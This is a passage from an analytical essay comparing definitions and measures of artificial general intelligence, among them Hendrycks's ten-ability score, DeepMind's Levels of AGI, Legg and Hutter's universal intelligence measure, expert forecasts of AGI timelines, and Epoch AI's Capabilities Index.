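A language model can seem to remember last week's work if somebody puts a record of it into the context window, the text the model can take in at once. It can also search for facts it does not reliably know. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and excludes them from its tests of memory. It argues that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated information. *Continual Learning*, a blog post that discusses the definition,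 agrees, based on experience with large coding projects, and notes that a model loses whatever no longer fits in its context.

The opposing view is that this penalises a system for being built differently from a person. The definition requires an AI to match an educated adult, but doesn't specify how. Adults write things down to help them remember. A psychologist testing a patient's memory would take away the patient's notebook, but an employer has no reason to take away an employee's.

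The rule is also hard to apply consistently. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, arguably using its strength in writing to make up for weak logic. The testers ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which can do this when a question seems to need it, and did not count it as a contortion. They allow web search for questions about current affairs, which makes up for the model's lack of information from after its training. They also award up to three points for generating images and short videos. Without tools, no adult can produce a video of a bear catching a fish, but Hendrycks and his co-authors accept the machine's output as a stand-in for imagination.

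These decisions could determine whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a system is perfect at the other nine abilities and remembers by keeping files of notes, which it consults in each new session. If the files are an external tool, it gets nothing for storage and scores 90%. If they are part of the system, it could score 100%. The paper suggests that a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights would count as real memory, but users may see no difference between such a module and the notes.

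A fairer test would leave the notes in place and make the task longer. If workarounds are as poor as their critics believe, a system that depends on them will lose track during a month of real work and score lower. If the system remembers what a competent colleague would, it is hard to see what ability it lacks. Reynolds similarly distinguishes supports that extend a system's abilities from those that substitute for missing ones, though a month-long trial would not always be enough to distinguish them.

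### How the definition does on the four questions

Competent judges would agree on much of the score, since many tasks have a numerical pass mark. They would agree less about an essay or a synthetic voice, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect totals to vary somewhat between graders. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

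Judging by these two models, the criteria do not indicate a single property in machines. There is much better reason to group the ten abilities together in people.

Some of the results hold under any reasonable change in the method. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so GPT-4 can't come out ahead under any set of weights or value of p. Neither model is near 100%. The distance to AGI depends much more on the formula, which can give GPT-5 any score from 0 to 64%. The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks require top exam grades and a place in the top tenth on Raven's puzzles, so most graduates would presumably fall short.

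Reaching the AGI threshold may predict little about the consequences, and Hendrycks and his co-authors do not claim that it does. They say the score does not directly predict automation, and they separately list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, another could attack power grids and banks, and a third could carry out all of AI research without human help. An AI that could take down a power grid might still not qualify as AGI because it failed a test of long-term memory, such as remembering a limerick for two days. People worried about such systems would do better to test for those abilities directly.

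## Google DeepMind's levels and the choice of comparison group

Hendrycks and his co-authors set a single threshold for AGI, a score of 100%. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed several. Their paper *Position*, usually known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Shane Legg, one of its authors, had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel.

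| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that followed typed commands | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
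| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". Level 0 covers calculators and other software without AI. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence.

The grid makes it easier to compare other definitions of AGI. People who seemed to disagree about whether AGI existed had often just required different levels of performance. Two researchers claimed in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that claim at Emerging. They place OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, at Exceptional. Most other definitions come closest to Competent.

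Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully independent agent. A more capable system can fill more of these roles, but people still choose among them, so a system's level on the grid does not determine how much power it has. For example, a learner may have to drive by hand even when cars can drive themselves, and a company could restrict an Exceptional AGI to answering questions.

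### What the grid leaves open

A system's overall level is the highest one it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, so it can fail a few and still qualify. Morris and colleagues decline to specify the required share, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

"Levels of AGI" does not list the tasks either. It proposes a broad set covering language, mathematics, social skills and creativity, along with learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Testers would keep adding to the set. The ability to do physical tasks would make a system more general, but a system could qualify as AGI without it.

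"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing should be compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This definition works less well for chess, where "skilled" could mean everyone who knows the rules, including many who play badly, or only people who enter tournaments. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the humans may use tools, including AI. If they could use the system being tested, it would be hard for the system to outperform them by much, however capable it became.

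Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the grid for grading performance finely while treating every system as either narrow or general, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed several levels of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

### The cognitive framework of 2026

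In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a more detailed plan for testing, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

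Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same private tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. The results form a profile with no total score, unlike the ten-ability score. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness (the software around it), and that a memory test means little if the system can search the web.

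Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe helped to write both papers, but the new one changes the comparison group from the skilled adults used in 2023 to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For specialised work, this is a much lower standard, because the median adult in that sample cannot draft a contract or read a brain scan.

Still, beating the median on all ten faculties is harder than beating it on one. If people's scores on the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. If the scores followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would. A system that just passed would therefore have a better all-round profile than most people in the sample.

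Nobody can yet apply the framework in full. The profiles Burnell and colleagues published are for imaginary systems, because there are few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

### One system, three comparison groups

An imaginary system shows how much depends on the choice of people.

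| Task | Share of all adults it beats | Share of practising professionals it beats | Beats the best specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a contract | 99% | 70% | No |
| Diagnosing a patient from written notes | 99% | 80% | No |
| Writing software | 99% | 92% | No |
| Proving theorems | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Running a month-long project | 60% | 20% | No |

The system beats the typical adult at all five tasks, so by that standard it is AGI. It beats the typical professional at four of them, so by that standard it is AGI only if one failure is acceptable. It beats the best specialist at only one task, and few people would call that AGI.

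Its level on DeepMind's scale varies just as much, even though its abilities stay the same. If four tasks out of five are enough, the system is Exceptional compared with all adults and Competent compared with professionals. If all five are necessary, it drops to Competent compared with all adults and Emerging compared with professionals.

Some writers use a different name for each comparison group. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses "weak" AGI for systems at the level of an average human and "partial" AGI for those at expert level on most tasks. Without such labels, writers can easily switch groups by accident. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, although by their own rule they should have compared it with people who can draw.

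The same problem affects a newer measure. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) treat a system's AGI level as the lowest point of its uneven profile and propose measuring the unevenness too. For each task, they calculate how far the model's score is above or below the human average, in standard deviations of the human scores, and cap the result at 3 in either direction. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks.

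Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on a mathematics contest where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation was 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above average. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average. Its jaggedness index for these two tasks is 1.5. But people qualify for the contest by doing well in an earlier one, whereas the puzzle scores come from ordinary adults. If ordinary adults had taken the contest, most would have scored close to zero, and Gemini's result would have been capped at 3 standard deviations above average. Its jaggedness index would then be 2.0, a third higher.

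The right comparison group depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant should compare the system with the accountants she could hire. Someone worried about cyberattacks should compare it with expert programmers, as the jaggedness paper suggests, because beating the average adult at hacking is almost no evidence of danger. The typical adult is a suitable comparison for the older question of whether a machine can think as broadly as a person. People use the term AGI for all three purposes, so it has no fixed comparison group.

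### Forecasts under different definitions

Forecasters often don't give later dates to harder definitions of AGI, as they should if they took the definitions seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Under this definition, the system could cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

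| Event | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |

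The AI Impacts figures come from a survey published in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Being better at every task is in most respects the harder standard, because it allows no exceptions and no extra cost. Yet the median date for meeting it is eight years earlier than the median given by the institute's experts.

The real gap is larger, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives at all. The experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. For someone with exactly these median views, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so this happens between those years.

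Some of this is explained by who responded. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and only about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Different groups can give very different forecasts even when the definition stays the same. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on Metaculus's definition. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus itself for the harder checklist was November 2030. These forecasts were made four eventful years apart, so the date matters as well.

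AI Impacts' two questions allow a cleaner comparison, because both went to researchers from the same pool at the same time. AI Impacts says the answers always differ greatly. The forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the forecast for tasks in the 2023 survey, and 56 years later in the latest one. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. On these answers, full automation should therefore come no later than 2042, but the researchers put it more than half a century later.

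According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though the wording probably contributes. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a judge and all the obstacles to replacing one, while "every task" stays abstract. Whatever the cause, the researchers surveyed were not simply reporting a date they had already worked out.

Even careful summaries change the definition. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2047 date from the 2023 survey as a forecast for AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a far lower bar than the one AI Impacts set. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute words its own definition differently, using "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile. A lower bar can also lead respondents to say that AGI already exists instead of forecasting when it will arrive.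 Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled in October 2026 said that AGI already exists. The poll's definition required only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

### Whether intelligence is a neutral measure

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that choosing which tasks belong in a test of intelligence depends on political, social and ethical values, partly because people want different futures for technology and partly because intelligence is itself a value-laden concept. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares intelligence with health and well-being, which also carry assumptions about what is desirable. On this view, people who disagree about AGI may agree on the facts but care about different abilities.

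Statistics cannot remove value judgments from the choice of tasks, because factor analysis covers only the tests that somebody chose to give. Morris and colleagues say the tasks should be ones people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. A benchmark based on office work and one based on teaching small children would both meet that description, but they could rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

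This does not make the measurements arbitrary, because whether a system beats 90% of a chosen group of people on chosen tasks is a matter of fact. *Unsocial Intelligence* does not object to value-laden assumptions as long as people state them openly. For example, an AI laboratory could say whose work it had in mind when it chose its tests.

Defenders of the levels can reply that a graded scale handles disagreement better than a single threshold. Aguilera Briones credits it with making it harder to raise the standard after a system has met it. A sceptic can say that a system rated Competent is not yet Expert, but the Competent rating stands. This reply addresses disputes about how high the standard should be, but not disputes about which tasks to test, since people who choose different tasks will put the same system on different levels. Aguilera Briones also points out that no set procedure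 governs changes to the levels or the tests, and that the laboratory that wrote them still makes those decisions.

### How useful the levels are

Competent judges could agree on a system's percentile for a single task, but not yet on its overall level, because nobody has settled which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues call their own 2023 ratings approximate. The levels describe minimum performance across many abilities rather than a single property, and that minimum is useful to know even if the abilities have nothing else in common. The overall rating changes easily, as the imaginary system showed, and switching the comparison group from school-leavers to professionals can change it more than a new generation of models would.

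Morris and colleagues hoped that each level would correspond to particular risks. They expected widespread job losses around Expert, and the most extreme dangers mainly at Exceptional and above. The jaggedness paper weakens that link by accepting that a system with very strong abilities in the right areas could transform society long before its weakest abilities reached AGI level. But Morris and colleagues still think the weakest abilities matter, because a system that is brilliant at mathematics but has almost no memory or ability to plan is unlikely to have much effect. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by checking whether a system's weakest ability predicts how well it does real jobs. Burnell and colleagues say this work still needs to be done.

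## Legg and Hutter's universal measure, one scale for every agent

The definitions so far all compare machines with people, so somebody has to choose which people and which tasks to use. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid both choices in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposed a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, chatbots and anything else that can act.

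Legg and Hutter collected experts' definitions of human intelligence, summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula. An IQ score would not work as a universal measure because it ranks a person within a group, and the range of machines keeps changing.

The scale has no pass mark, so anyone using it to define AGI would still have to choose one. But if the formula worked, "more intelligent" would mean the same thing for every agent, and it would be a matter of fact whether humans were still the most intelligent agents on Earth.

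### How the score works

An agent here is anything that takes actions and gets back observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which comes up half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess, so the game tests learning as well as skill. Rewards take the place of instructions, just as treats can teach a dog a trick that nobody could explain to it.

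The formula covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics falls outside this class. They also limit the total reward in each environment to 1.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people would say that 10 comes after 2, 4, 6 and 8. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers when k runs from 1 to 4, but it gives 58 when k is 5. People who set intelligence tests want the answer 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simple patterns.

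Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so they also need a reference machine, a theoretical computer that in effect fixes the programming language.

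In symbols, the score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity on the reference machine. The Σ means that we add up the products for all computable environments.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that remembers which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because almost every environment has some pattern it can use. Its score rises further if it also remembers its own recent actions, and again if it plans a step ahead. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, ranks below even the simplest of these learners because it can only play chess. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment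 consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

### A score that nobody can compute

No program can find the shortest program in every case, so nobody can calculate the score exactly or build AIXI. Legg and Hutter think a definition can be sound even if it can't be computed. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no pattern, even though no finite set of tests can rule out every pattern. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test. They call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that more computing brings an estimate closer to the true score, but nobody can tell how close it is.

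The weights are a bigger problem. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. A program that simulated an office or a classroom would presumably be much longer, so the work people care about would count for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter admit they do not know how well a person would score. They suggest that the human brain is so specialised for its own senses that people might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

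The score also ignores the resources an agent uses to think and how quickly it thinks. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person. Hutter took up the speed of thinking in later work.

### Changing the reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments. One rewards an agent for repeating its last action, and the other rewards it for alternating between two actions. Agent A is good at repeating and agent B is good at alternating. On machine 1, the shortest program for the repeating environment is one bit long and the shortest for the alternating environment is two bits long. On machine 2, the lengths are reversed.

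| | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Alternating | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **A's score** | | | **0.475** | **0.275** |
| **B's score** | | | **0.35** | **0.55** |

On machine 1, A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.475 and beats B. On machine 2, B wins by a larger margin, although neither agent has changed. A leads only when the repeating environment has more than 9/7 times the weight of the alternating one, so a one-bit difference in program length can decide which agent scores higher.

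Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. They took some comfort from a theorem that switching reference machines changes the complexity of anything by no more than the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. An extra 100 bits hardly matter for a string of a trillion digits, but each bit halves an environment's weight, so 100 bits can change the weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of machine to have little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, but they did not prove it.

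Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect could be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they devised reference machines that give nearly all the weight to a trap. In one trap, the first action AIXI would choose leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. On another machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

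Traps exist under the original weights too. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes, but anyone who says yes to the thirteenth is shot. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want to reward choices that are likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if those choices sometimes fail. With a badly chosen machine, though, environments that punish sensible behaviour can determine almost the whole score.

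Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of "natural" that could be used to exclude such machines. One researcher tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the method gives no stable answer. Another idea is to require short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. Short translations also don't guarantee sensible behavior. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that needs at most ten extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one, yet makes AIXI follow an arbitrary rule as long as AIXI expects to earn more than 0.001 by doing so.

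The choice of machine matters much less for prediction than for action, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. A system that predicts a sequence makes only a limited number of extra mistakes on a different machine, because it sees the right answer each time and can correct a bad starting assumption. An agent sees only the results of what it tries. If it starts by assuming that leaving a certain path is fatal, it may stay on the path forever and never find out that it was wrong.

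### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in 1997, offer a more general argument against any universal scale. In the version for learning, all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally.

Suppose, for example, that a system is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and must predict the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, then after 00 the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0. A system that always predicts that the pattern will continue will be right half the time, and so will one that always predicts that it will break.

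Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure because they do not count all environments equally. If 000 is simpler than 001, it gets more weight, and the system that expects patterns to continue scores higher. They are right, but the ranking of the two systems then depends entirely on the weights.

Leike and Hutter proved something similar without averaging. Across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second, and another does the opposite. The ranking of any two agents therefore depends on the weights, unlike the ranking of systems B and C in the first section. Even a person and a machine that does nothing can't be ranked until someone chooses weights.

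*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, published in February 2026, also uses a no-free-lunch argument against Legg and Hutter. Its authors, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, call the definition infeasible because an agent that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Their argument overlooks the measure's weights, which make nearly all of those tasks negligible. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can get as close as we like to AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do over a long enough period. The table of actions would be enormous, so a high score may well be out of reach in practice, but the measure can still rank weaker agents.

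Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argued in a 2017 essay that minds differ along many dimensions rather than on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do. Kelly is right about the many dimensions, but for intelligence, as for health, they rule out an overall comparison only when each side is clearly better at something important.

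### Theorems about tasks and pass marks

Angshul Majumdar turned the claim that generality is relative into a set of theorems in *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026). In his framework, a system can be AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources.

The system must also satisfy all nine of the following requirements. It has to do well on most tasks, learn new ones quickly, benefit from earlier experience, combine skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue goals, use tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints. To meet the tool requirement, the system must have a higher average score with tools than without them. On a strict reading, a system that already had a perfect score without tools would fail, because its score could not improve.

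Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. To prove it, he takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, then considers two worlds, each containing only one of the tasks. He concludes that a date for AGI has no formal meaning unless the forecaster specifies the tasks. That is a fair criticism of many predictions, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, which lists its tests.

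In a second theorem, Majumdar says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system fail the definition, but his proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail 5% of its tasks and currently fails 1%, someone would have to replace about 4% of the mix with tasks it cannot do to make it fail the definition. A tiny change is enough only for a system already at the limit, which is true of any test with a pass mark.

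Majumdar also proves that if we may choose any mix of tasks, a system's lowest possible average equals its score on its worst task. A definition still need not depend on the mix, since a system that scores above the pass mark on every task will have an average above it for every mix. But a definition that requires a pass on every mix is demanding, because one bad score is enough to fail.

Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The proof that no system can be robust against every kind of change works only if the definition allows no failures. Another theorem limits the average gap between a system's scores on practice tasks and on new ones to at most √(2I/n), where n is the number of practice tasks and I is how much information the system took from them. A smaller I lowers this limit, which makes good practice scores better evidence of ability on new tasks, yet Majumdar concludes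 that they are unreliable evidence of broad ability when I is small.

Majumdar argues that no finite number of tests can settle whether a system meets a threshold for every possible mix of tasks. For example, a system that fails 6% of its tasks when the limit is 5% will pass ten random tests in a row more than half the time. A hundred tests would almost certainly turn up some failures, but it would take thousands to tell 6% from 5% reliably. So the problem is serious mainly for systems close to the limit.

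He also uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, to argue that no program can examine the code of every possible agent and always determine correctly whether it is AGI. People can still test a particular agent, for example by running it on each task if the definition has a fixed list of tasks with time limits.

### Whether humans are general

LeCun and his co-authors argue that human intelligence is not general either. They think evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that we fail to notice because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a programmer can quite easily write a program that beats him, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Many animals also do things people can't do well, such as navigating by echoes.

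Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had rejected similar arguments in 2025, saying that the critics were confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. As LeCun and his co-authors describe his argument, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

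Both sides use standards that fail to separate people from much simpler things. An ordinary laptop could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, yet few people would call it extremely general. No physical system can handle more than a tiny share of all possible problems. For example, a rule might take the answers to 300 yes-or-no questions and return a single yes or no. Most such rules have no description much shorter than a full table of their outputs, which would have 2^300 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a person isn't general because he can't learn most of these rules, then no physical system is general either.

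The chess example shows that a narrow system can be much better than any person at one task, but it is little evidence of how many different things a person can learn. People also wrote the chess programs, so whether "humans" are bad at chess depends partly on whether we let them use what they built.

The two sides are closer on what to measure. LeCun and his co-authors propose aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do, and that can also fill the gaps in human ability. They would judge progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Hassabis's argument also rests on the ability to learn.

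### Generality in a structured world

The best reply to the no free lunch argument is that our world has patterns and isn't a random pick from all possible worlds. Objects usually stay where we leave them, the same arithmetic works for money and bricks, and people who spoke English yesterday still speak it today, so what an agent learns in one situation is often useful in another. An agent can be general relative to this world even if it would do no better than chance in a world without patterns. Majumdar's framework allows for this, since he accepts definitions that cover only a structured set of task mixes.

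In practice, knowledge of this world may be more useful than a high universal score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth. Google's driving software would be a much better choice, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

The same point affects the case for Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. If simple theories often work well, that is presumably because of what our world is like. We could then choose test environments that resemble our world, without deriving their weights from program length.

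However, this only narrows the choice of tasks, and somebody still has to weight them. The weights would matter less if systems that were good at one kind of task were usually good at the others. That has to be checked against data, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is one attempt to find a common scale in test results.

### Which definitions the objections affect

The no-free-lunch theorems and the reference machine problem count against definitions that cover every computable environment, but not against Metaculus's checklists or the ten-ability score, which cover a limited set of human tasks and don't use program lengths as weights. The argument that humans are specialised is mainly an objection to calling human-level systems "general". *A Definition of AGI* could drop that word and keep its tests.

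Every threshold definition depends on which tasks it includes, and also on how it weights them unless it requires a system to pass every task. Any threshold also gives unreliable verdicts on systems close to it.

The universal measure does worse on the four questions than its precision suggests. Two judges who agreed on a reference machine would be talking about the same number, but neither could calculate it, so they would also have to agree on how to estimate it. The score is a single quantity by construction, but it need not reflect a single underlying ability, since two agents can get the same total by succeeding in completely different environments.

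The measure's rankings can change with the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter found that their ranking of very simple agents stayed the same under natural choices, but no comparable result exists for a person and an advanced AI system, the comparison people usually want. As they argue, an extremely high score on a sensible machine would indicate a powerful learner, but a moderate score would be much harder to interpret, because most of it would come from tiny games that have little to do with drafting a contract or running a power station.

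## The Epoch Capabilities Index, one scale found in test scores

AI systems that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A rank correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

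This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI. Epoch starts from the scores and looks for the number that best predicts them for each model, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors start from a theory of human abilities.

### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the one that many exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. They give each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve then predicts the score:

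score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model's predicted score is 50%, because C_m − D_b is then 0 and σ(0) is 1/2.

The slope controls how fast the score rises around that point. The curve is steep if all the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most of them. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes it shallow. The predictions below are for two invented benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 2.

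| Model's capability | Score if the slope is 2 | Score if the slope is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 73% | 95% |
| 3.0 | 88% | 100% |

For comparison, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 in the paper's units and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X took only an old test and scored 50%, model Z took only a new, harder test and scored 80%, and model Y took both, scoring 95% on the old test and 50% on the new one. If both tests have a slope of 1, a score of s puts a model ln(s/(1 − s)) units above the test's difficulty, which is 2.94 for 95% and 1.39 for 80%. So Y is 2.94 units above X, Z is 1.39 above Y, and Z is 4.33 above X. The comparison is meaningful only if the two tests measure much the same ability, because the arithmetic would give 4.33 even if the old test covered reading and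 the new one chess.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, after leaving out models with three or fewer scores. A computer then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predictions closest to the real results. The scores alone don't determine the scale, since adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change any prediction. So they gave WinoGrande, the larger set of pronoun questions that Metaculus mentions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which left 253 numbers to estimate.

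One number per model predicts benchmark scores quite well. On average, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

### From GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled these units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It refits the index when new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. The scores below come from several editions of the index.

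| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 155 |
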